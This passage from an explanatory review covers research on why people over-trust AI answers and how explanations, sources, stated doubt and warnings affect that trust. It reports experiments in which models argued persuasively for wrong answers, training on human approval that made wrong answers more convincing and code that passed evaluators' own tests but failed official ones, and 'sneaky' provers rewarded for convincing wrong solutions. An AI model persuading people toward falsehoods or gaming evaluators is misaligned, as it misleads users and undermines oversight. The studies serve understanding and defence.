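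Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. Few students considered themselves advanced, so we can't infer much about real experts from this. The result does suggest that moderate knowledge doesn't help much unless a person also makes the effort to use it.

### The quiz where the AI's lead shrank

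In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people seemed to adapt. The rate at which they complied with Claude began about 13 points above the rate for human persuaders and fell by about 1 point with each question, while the human rate stayed level. At that pace, Claude would still have been about 4 points ahead on the tenth and last question. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead of the human persuaders from the earlier experiment and lost 0.8 points per question.

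The researchers revealed the correct answers only at the end of the study, when they also told the quiz takers whether their partner had been a person or an AI. So any learning before then must have come from the conversations and from what people already knew.

Compliance with Claude fell mainly when it argued for wrong answers, by 1.58 points per question, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.45 when it argued for right ones. Claude had moved people about equally far from their unaided answers in each direction, so if quiz takers had stopped listening to it altogether, both should have fallen by similar amounts. The pattern looks more like closer scrutiny than general distrust, although the researchers did not report a test of the difference between the two declines.

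Liu and colleagues also compared compliance before and after a quiz taker saw through a false argument, meaning that the person stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued against it. Compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% with Claude and from 67.0% to 57.4% with DeepSeek. With human persuaders, it hardly changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

This analysis was exploratory, and people who see through one false argument may also know the answers to later questions. But that knowledge should have lowered compliance with human persuaders too, and it didn't. Quiz takers may also have grown tired of the models' style. When the researchers had a newer Claude model count repeated turns of phrase and rhetorical habits, it found about five per conversation partner for Claude and three for people. Repetition could explain why only the models lost influence, but not why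 they lost it mainly when their arguments were false.

### Why did the quiz takers adapt when the students didn't?

The most likely reason is that the quiz takers could catch more errors by themselves. People working alone got about 70% of the quiz right, and some items were very easy. One asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong", and almost everyone would notice if a model argued for the wrong answer. The students did no better than guessing on their questions.

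*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) explains how people can use their own confidence in place of feedback when judging an adviser. If you are sure of your answer and the adviser disagrees, you can treat the disagreement as evidence that the adviser is unreliable.

Researchers tested this with 46 people who judged which of two boxes contained more dots, over 500 rounds. Four virtual advisers were each right either 80% or 60% of the time. The more accurate advisers influenced participants more, including in the group that never learned whether individual answers were right. The researchers had adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 71% of the time without advice, close to the figure for the quiz.

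A little arithmetic shows why this matters. If a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a two-option question with this probability:

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an always-right adviser 70% of the time and with an always-wrong one 30% of the time, a difference that becomes noticeable after a few questions. Someone who is right 50% of the time will agree with both advisers half the time, so they can't use agreement to tell which adviser is right.

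Jones and colleagues created the second situation on purpose. In the first four conversations, students were right on half of the questions, and every model agreed with them on half. The students were as confident about their wrong answers as their right ones, so a student who used that confidence to judge the models would have marked down the always-right model as often as the always-wrong one. The researchers suggest this may have prevented the kind of learning Pescetelli and Yeung found.

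The same problem arises outside the laboratory when a person and a model share a misconception. The person takes the model's agreement as a sign that it is reliable, although both are wrong.

The two results may also be closer than they look. A decline of 1 or 2 points per question adds up to only 4 to 8 points by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small with 35 to 50 students in each group of the second experiment. The quiz had twice as many questions per person, and several hundred people talked to each model.

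Motivation may also have contributed, since only the quiz takers could earn money for accuracy. The quiz takers' warning is a less likely explanation, because Jones and colleagues also warned students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

Together, the experiments suggest that people who know enough to catch some of the AI's errors can become somewhat more sceptical without feedback, but only slowly. Claude was wrong in half of its conversations, far more often than a current chatbot is on easy questions, and still had much of its influence after ten conversations.

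### Which everyday uses give feedback?

People can check some chatbot answers within minutes. A faulty spreadsheet formula can return an error or an obviously wrong total, and a user following directions to a phone setting either finds it or doesn't. But even a clear result can be misleading. In the experiments on human approval, programs passed the evaluators' own simple tests but failed the official ones.

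Jones and colleagues distinguish three situations in which feedback is poor:

- It can come too late, as with advice on investments, diet or a career, when the person may have forgotten what the model said.
- It can have several possible causes. A rejected job application may reflect the model's advice on the cover letter, or a stronger candidate.
- It may never come. Nobody will settle what would have happened if someone had handled a quarrel with a friend differently, and many historical and political questions stay open.

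The homeowner who takes down a legal metal fence on a model's advice is in the last group, because nothing later reveals the mistake.

Feedback in the experiments was also unusually trustworthy, because the screen showed the correct answer and students had no reason to doubt it. Outside the experiments, someone who finds a website that contradicts a chatbot has to decide which to believe, and the chatbot can defend its answer when challenged.

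When a model is rarely wrong, users have few errors to learn from. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and a user checks one answer in ten. Over 200 answers, the user will make 20 checks and find about one error, while the other 19 checks will suggest that the model is reliable. The user's trust will be mostly justified, but the checks will give little idea of where the remaining errors are. People may also struggle to predict from a model's successes and failures in one field how it will do in another, according to research cited in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. Experience checking a model's code, for example, may do little to help a programmer judge its tax advice.

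Most research on people and AI can't show how people learn when to stop believing the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which only 6 told participants how their decisions had turned out. In the paper's own comparison of earlier experiments, explanations helped people and AI do better together mainly when participants received this feedback. Other differences between the experiments could explain that result. But if feedback is the reason, experiments without it may underestimate how useful explanations become when people can learn from each outcome which ones to believe.

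## What makes an explanation something a user can check?

A reader who isn't told the right answer may still be able to catch an error by checking the explanation. An explanation is checkable if the reader can test its claims against something else, such as a document or a calculation, with less effort than solving the problem alone. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*) argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they allow this kind of checking.

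Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 tasks from earlier experiments, noting for each whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. They judged that the explanation allowed checking in five tasks, and the pair did better in all five. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, seeing just the AI's answer and its confidence had the same effect. Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results were public, so the pattern may look neater than it is.

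### Mazes, quotations, diagnoses and forecasts

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall, even when finding a route takes a long time.

This check has limits. A route that crosses a wall doesn't work, but it doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them doesn't answer it. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each. The law school test fits this idea, since the students who corrected the most errors had read comments on all four options.

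A quoted sentence can be as easy to check as a route. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trusted encyclopaedia, the user can confirm the answer by reading the quote. But quoting doesn't always help. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly rates a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The user would have to read the whole review to find that out, which is the task the AI was supposed to save them.

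Diagnoses are harder to check. A patient can confirm the symptoms an explanation mentions, but not that they point to one disease rather than another. Sometimes an explanation reveals an obvious flaw, such as an AI diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. The doctor then knows not to trust the reasoning but still has to make a diagnosis, and the AI's could even be right.

Forecasts have a further problem, because the outcome partly depends on things nobody can know yet. An explanation of why a prisoner will reoffend after release may get every fact about the prisoner right and still be wrong about whether the prisoner reoffends.

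Fok and Weld consider checkability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. An unfaithful explanation can still let a reader confirm the answer, as Claude's account of its addition did. A list of all the numbers inside a model would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

### When is a check worth the effort?

People don't always check an answer just because they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They state this in words, but it can also take the form of an inequality. A person checks an answer when

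*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *C* is the time and effort that checking takes. The left side is the loss the person can expect to avoid by checking.

Suppose a chatbot tells an airline passenger that their ticket includes a suitcase. If that is wrong, the passenger will pay £60 at the airport. They think there is a 10% chance of an error and a 90% chance that a check would catch it, so checking saves 0.1 × 0.9 × £60 = £5.40 on average. Finding and reading the ticket conditions would take half an hour, which the passenger values at £6, so they accept the answer without checking. If the chatbot quotes the relevant sentence and links to it, checking is worthwhile because it takes only two minutes, which the passenger values at 40p. If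 the fee were only £4, the expected saving would be 36p, and even the quick check would not be worth it.

The inequality also shows how a convincing explanation can discourage checking. If fluent writing lowers the passenger's estimate of the chance of an error from 10% to 0.5%, the expected saving from checking appears to be 27p, so they skip even the two-minute check. If the real chance is still 10%, the expected saving was £5.40.

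Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the correct exit from a maze with four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was correct about 80% of the time. When it explained a wrong answer, the route it showed went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, drawing the route did not measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the route.
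- Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same route but were no better than having no explanation.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.
- When people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation, they gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn route than for written directions.

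The drawn and written routes differed only in how much effort they took to check, which makes the comparison especially useful. The effort of matching words to shapes may also be part of why written explanations helped less with visual puzzles than with law school questions. But the mazes were an unusually favourable test, because every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible mistake. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may have no mistake that a reader could see.

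### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources in the same experiment, with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

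For each question, participants saw a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI. The researchers had prepared the replies using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. A reply could be right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. They could open the links but were told not to search the web, and they did not find out which answers were right. Everyone got the same pay however well they did.

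The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column averages their accuracy over right and wrong replies.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

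When participants saw only an answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions where the wrong answer seemed more plausible.

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped them tell the two apart, raising acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. But participants still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources but no explanation.

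Which format works best depends on how often the AI is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. If people keep responding the same way, sources with an explanation give better results than sources alone when the AI is right more than 57% of the time.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so other differences between the questions could have contributed to this gap.

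Checking the Brazil answer takes one simple division, yet most participants accepted answers that contradicted their accompanying explanations. An easy check doesn't help readers who see no reason to do it, and these participants had no money at stake.

### Do people open the sources?

In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Participants who opened sources spent about twice as long on a question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Part of that gap may come from differences between the people who chose to open sources and those who didn't. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant sources that were mostly accurate, so the experiment shows what good sources can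 do.

People seem to open sources even less often in everyday searches. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they very rarely clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) puts the figure at 1% of visits to pages with a summary. It counted only the first three links, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Many of the answers probably weren't worth checking, but readers who open sources this rarely have few chances to catch errors.

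Chatbot users may check a little more often. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates in the study. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

### Do the sources support the claims?

A citation may lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected Google's AI summaries for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. They used a model to compare each cited statement with the cited pages they could retrieve. The model found support for 47.1% of these statements. It was stricter than human checkers, so the researchers adjusted the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Factual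 claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the summaries.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after their child bumped their head. The summary told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models that could search the web. It found that 30.6% misrepresented the source, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. Most citations were either fully supported or had no basis in the source, so a reader who opened the page could often have told whether it supported the claim. In addition, 27.1% of citations were to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Claude Haiku represented its sources most accurately, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable,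 but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented them.

These rates depend heavily on the questions, the system and the method of checking. Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier study of simpler, non-medical searches in which only 11% of claims lacked support. Both larger studies relied on AI judges, although the researchers compared samples of the AI judgements with human ones.

Citations also don't reliably show that an answer is right. In the health summaries, accuracy was unrelated to how well the sources supported the statements, and summaries without citations scored about as well as those with them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant link between how often six chatbots cited sources and how accurate they were, though six chatbots are too few to rule out a link.

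One possible reason is that a system writes its answer first and then looks for pages that match. The citations would then support the answer without showing where it came from. Readers may not make that distinction. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its replies at least partly explained how it had reached its answers, in some cases because the replies cited sources.

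The sources an AI cites may themselves be AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used detection software on the pages cited by four AI search engines and classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated. A reader who opens such a page to check a claim may find the same mistake, generated by another model.

Citations can work better when they lead straight to the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that analyses data such as visits to an online shop. Its citations let users click on a claim to see the analysis steps behind it. Participants seemed to rate the chatbot's wrong claims as less accurate when they came with these citations than when they came with computer code or no explanation.

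### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to make its reasoning easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They had found that training a model only to get the right answer made it more accurate but made its solutions harder to follow. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

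The researchers then trained two models against each other. The larger one, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, judged them:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince it.
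3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so it learns to catch tricks that fooled the previous one. The process then repeats.

The idea is that reasoning a weaker model can check should also be easier for people to check. Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often right. People became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

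Unlike the training on human approval that made wrong answers more convincing, this method rewarded the helpful prover for being persuasive only when its answer was also right. It requires problems with known answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about legal advice or diagnosis.

The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, at roughly 60% against 80%, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another, the "translator", rewrite the solution in a form easier to check while keeping the same answer. The solver alone scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the older method.

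Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. If the solver is wrong, the translator should keep the wrong answer, so the translation helps only if it makes the mistake easier to find.

### Rewriting an uncheckable explanation

An invented example shows how this could work in ordinary language. Someone has an annual gym membership that ends on 28 February 2027. They give a chatbot the contract and ask for the last day on which they can cancel to avoid renewal. It replies:

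"You can cancel until 29 January 2027. Your membership ends on 28 February, and cancelling by 29 January gives the gym the full notice your contract requires, so you can leave without paying for another term."

The reply sounds reasonable, but it doesn't give the notice period or say where to find it. To check the date, the member would have to search the contract, which is what they had asked the chatbot to do. The table shows the explanation rewritten in four steps, with the answer unchanged.

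| Change | New text | What the member can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claims separated | "Your membership ends on 28 February 2027. You must give 30 days' notice. The last day to cancel is therefore 29 January." | The end date, the notice period and the calculation, one at a time |
| Evidence quoted and located | "Clause 8.1, page 3: 'Members on a monthly plan must give at least 30 days' notice.'" | Whether the clause exists and applies to them |
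| Assumptions stated | "This assumes that you are on a monthly plan and that notice counts from the day you send it." | Whether the assumptions are true |
| A test to run | "Search the contract for the word 'notice'. If another clause covers your plan, this date may be wrong." | Whether the chatbot missed a relevant clause |

The answer is wrong because the clause is for monthly plans, although the calculation and quotation are correct. The member knows that they pay annually, so they can spot the mistake from the stated assumption. The search then leads them to clause 8.2, which requires 60 days' notice for annual plans, so the real deadline is 30 December 2026.

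Each change makes a different kind of error easier to find. Separating the claims exposes mistakes in the calculation, and locating the quotation exposes invented evidence. In the trivia tournaments, citing specific clues from the question was also one of the better signs of a right answer. Stating assumptions helps when the reader has information that the model lacks, and the test can turn up evidence missing from the explanation.

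The test has to be able to prove the answer wrong. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is a weaker check than searching the contract because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, it sends the user back to the system that made the claim.

None of the studies described here tested all four changes together, but one experiment suggests that linking claims to evidence saves time. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to maths and reading questions. They took nearly 25% less time when highlights connected facts in the answer to the same facts in the question.

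The new version could also backfire if the member doesn't check it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to an unexplained wrong answer raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. A member who sees the clause number but ignores the words "monthly plan" might feel surer of the wrong date than before.

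## Do opposing arguments, stated doubt and warnings reduce over-trust?

Many readers can't check an explanation, and many who could don't bother. Developers can try to make them more careful by showing the case against an answer, the model's confidence in it, or a warning that the model makes mistakes. These measures may help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or they may only make people doubt every answer.

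A warning can make readers more sceptical of all answers, or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As in the first worked example, we can distinguish these effects by comparing the shares of right and wrong answers that readers accept. Suppose they accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. If a warning lowers those figures to 65% and 45%, the gap is still 20 points, so readers have become more sceptical but no better at spotting errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, then out of every 100 answers they would reject 13.5 more right ones and only 1.5 more wrong ones.

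### The case for an answer and the case against it

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 125 high-school graduates to five groups of 25. Participants knew some maths, physics and chemistry, but most could not solve the exam problems themselves. They judged whether each of DeepSeek R1's eight answers was right or wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of the traces, which is closer to what most chatbots show. The other two groups saw explanations written by a second model, DeepSeek V3. One of these groups saw one-sided explanations, which argued that the answer was correct. The other saw two-sided explanations, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not.

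The paper reports recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, which is the share of all judgements that were correct. Half of the AI's answers were right, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This gives the share of wrong answers accepted:

wrong answers accepted = recall + 100% − 2 × accuracy

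For two-sided explanations, that is 67.7 + 100 − 2 × 60.4, or 46.9%.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 | 43.6% |
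| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

The paper also lists the acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these figures by little more than a point. In both sets, people accepted wrong answers most often with one-sided explanations and least often with two-sided ones.

The false trust rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, gives a different ranking. It was highest when people saw no explanation. One-sided explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers, but the rate falls because the number of right answers they accept rises even more. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with no explanation would accept about 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones, so about 47% of the answers they accept would be wrong. With one-sided explanations, they would accept 75 right ones and 58 wrong ones, which lowers the rate to about 44%.

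Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their figures, the false-trust rate as they define it was lower with both, and their results include no significance tests. People did accept more errors with one-sided explanations, but only about five more in every hundred.

The sample is too small to settle any of these comparisons. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two-sided explanations and no explanation is only six or seven answers. If the explanations made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in three, even if each person's four judgements about wrong answers were independent.

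The results also don't clearly favour two-sided explanations over reasoning traces. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the gap between how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones was 20.8 points with both formats. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted both kinds of answer about 8 points less often than people who saw traces, so they were more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

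If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 73 of 100 answers correctly with traces and 66 with two-sided explanations. The two-sided format would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

A two-sided explanation can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the case against a wrong answer is stronger than the case against a right one. But a model can produce objections to a right answer too. In an example from the paper, R1 correctly solved a calculus problem using a symmetry rule. The case against its answer included a warning that the rule "might be misapplied" and a list of possible calculation mistakes. R1 had made none of these mistakes, but a reader who couldn't follow the calculation had no way to know that.

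Palod and colleagues also compared people by how well they knew each problem. When people thought they might solve a problem given more time, their judgements were 64.0% accurate with two-sided explanations, 61.7% with traces and 47.4% with no explanation. When they could not solve it, their judgements were slightly more accurate with traces than with two-sided explanations (58.9% against 56.7%), although the researchers recommend the two-sided format for such readers. These subgroups are smaller still, so differences of about 2 points are weak evidence that one format is better than the other.

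Participants said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces, although R1 had produced the traces and a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. Finding a trace helpful was a poor sign that the answer was correct. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and were right in 55.8% of their judgements. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and were right in 66.7% of their judgements.

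### Arguments for both answers when the AI is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea under more ordinary conditions, with an AI that was right three times out of four. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who knows an AI is usually right may read its explanation looking for reasons to agree.

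In the first study, 192 people answered four questions with two possible answers each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer and then questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked. Half read an argument for each of the two answers before the conversation.

People who had read both arguments ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others. Their accuracy had not improved significantly more, and copying the model's answers would have scored 75%. But in an exploratory analysis of the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. Those were only a quarter of the questions, so an improvement limited to them has little effect on the total. A 16-point rise on those questions, with no change on the rest, would raise overall accuracy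 by only 4 points.

The arguments also weakened the model's influence on people's confidence. Someone who started out 50% sure of the model's answer would typically be about 83% sure after the conversation alone, but only about 74% sure after also reading both arguments. This effect did not differ significantly between the model's right and wrong answers, so by this measure the arguments made people more sceptical of the model in general.

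The accuracy and confidence results can both be true because the researchers counted a person as correct if they gave the right answer more than a 50% chance. Someone whose confidence in a right answer falls from 90% to 75% still counts as correct, while someone whose confidence in a wrong answer falls from 55% to 45% becomes correct. A general increase in doubt could therefore raise accuracy where the model was wrong without lowering it elsewhere. But the model was usually right, so trusting it more was justified on average, and people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall.

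Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, but not always because they had spotted a flaw in its argument. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed that the model had contradicted itself, worked out the answer from information in its replies, or both. With a newer model that contradicts itself less, people would have fewer chances to catch errors this way.

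The second study gave people more time and let them check the AI's answers. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer and argument by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. The lists did not improve accuracy, which averaged 73% with them and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

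Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even ones that didn't settle the question. Ten people who did the same research without seeing an AI answer scored 73%, about the same as everyone else, though with so few people this is only a rough comparison.

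### Doubt in the model's own words

When a model chooses between options A, B, C and D, it gives each one a probability. The probability of the chosen option is the model's confidence, and it usually gives some indication of how likely the answer is to be right. The written explanation often doesn't reflect this confidence, so it can sound as assured at 45% as at 95%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches readers. In two experiments, 301 people saw questions with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (an older Google model) or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence in two ways.

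Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy, so if someone is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. People's estimates were much further off than the models' confidence, mostly because people overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who expected an AI to do better than that would have overestimated it for this reason alone.

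Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence scored 75% to 78%, while readers' estimates scored 59% or 60%, so the models' confidence contained useful information that their explanations mostly did not convey.

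In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation. Each version expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and was long, short or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence. Long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about 9.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence, but there was no sign of a real difference. The researchers varied length themselves, so this is better evidence about the effect of length than the correlations from the quiz chats, although the long versions also contained more reasons.

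The model's stated confidence strongly affected people's estimates, which were lower when the model's wording expressed doubt. On its own, this shows only that the wording made people more sceptical, because the researchers had varied it regardless of the model's actual confidence. They then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the estimates for the "not sure" version when confidence was low and for the "sure" version when it was high.

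In this simulation, where stated doubt varied with the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the default explanations and separated right answers from wrong ones better. The visual-puzzle experiment gave people this kind of information as numerical probabilities. No participant used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence, so the simulation can't show how people would respond once they had learned to rely on such wording.

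People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose another, they were right only 33% of the time. In the experiment, people who doubted the model's answer but had no better one couldn't look it up or ask someone, as readers normally can.

Asking a model to express doubt can also make its explanation worse. Asked about a moving cart that hits another cart and sticks to it, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When the researchers asked it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which makes no sense for two carts stuck together. Models may invent reasons for doubt on request, just as they invent reasons for a wrong answer. Matching a model's wording to its confidence also doesn't protect readers when the model is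 confident but wrong, because it will still sound sure.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's standard notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics (the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone), which the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements about the subject and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

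The article influenced readers about equally whether its stated author was a person or ChatGPT. Adding the disclaimer after the article had no detectable effect on its influence or on trust in AI. Another group first read a 174-word warning that AI can reproduce human biases and make false claims. The warning lowered their general trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had received no warning.

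The second experiment, with 620 people, used a more specific warning that AI can make up statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to fake experts. One of the arguments in its article cited a made-up professor who had supposedly found a 30% increase in innovation. The warning again lowered trust in AI without significantly reducing the article's influence, though this time the result was close to significance.

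A correction after the article did reduce its influence. The 77-word correction stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. People who received both the warning and the correction agreed with the article's position about as little as people who had never read it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warned readers may have been suspicious of the AI but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The correction supplied some of that knowledge, but someone first had to identify the article as misleading.

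None of the participants read an accurate article on the same subject, so the study can't show whether any of these measures helped people tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones. The warning might have made people doubt an accurate article just as much. The disclaimer did not make people more sceptical.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), similarly found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. In one study it describes, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students using ChatGPT to help with diagnoses followed its advice about as often whether or not they saw a warning that it can make mistakes.

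Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A general warning is meant to make people sceptical, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. It also doesn't include a way to check them. The sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were more useful because they contained information about the particular question.

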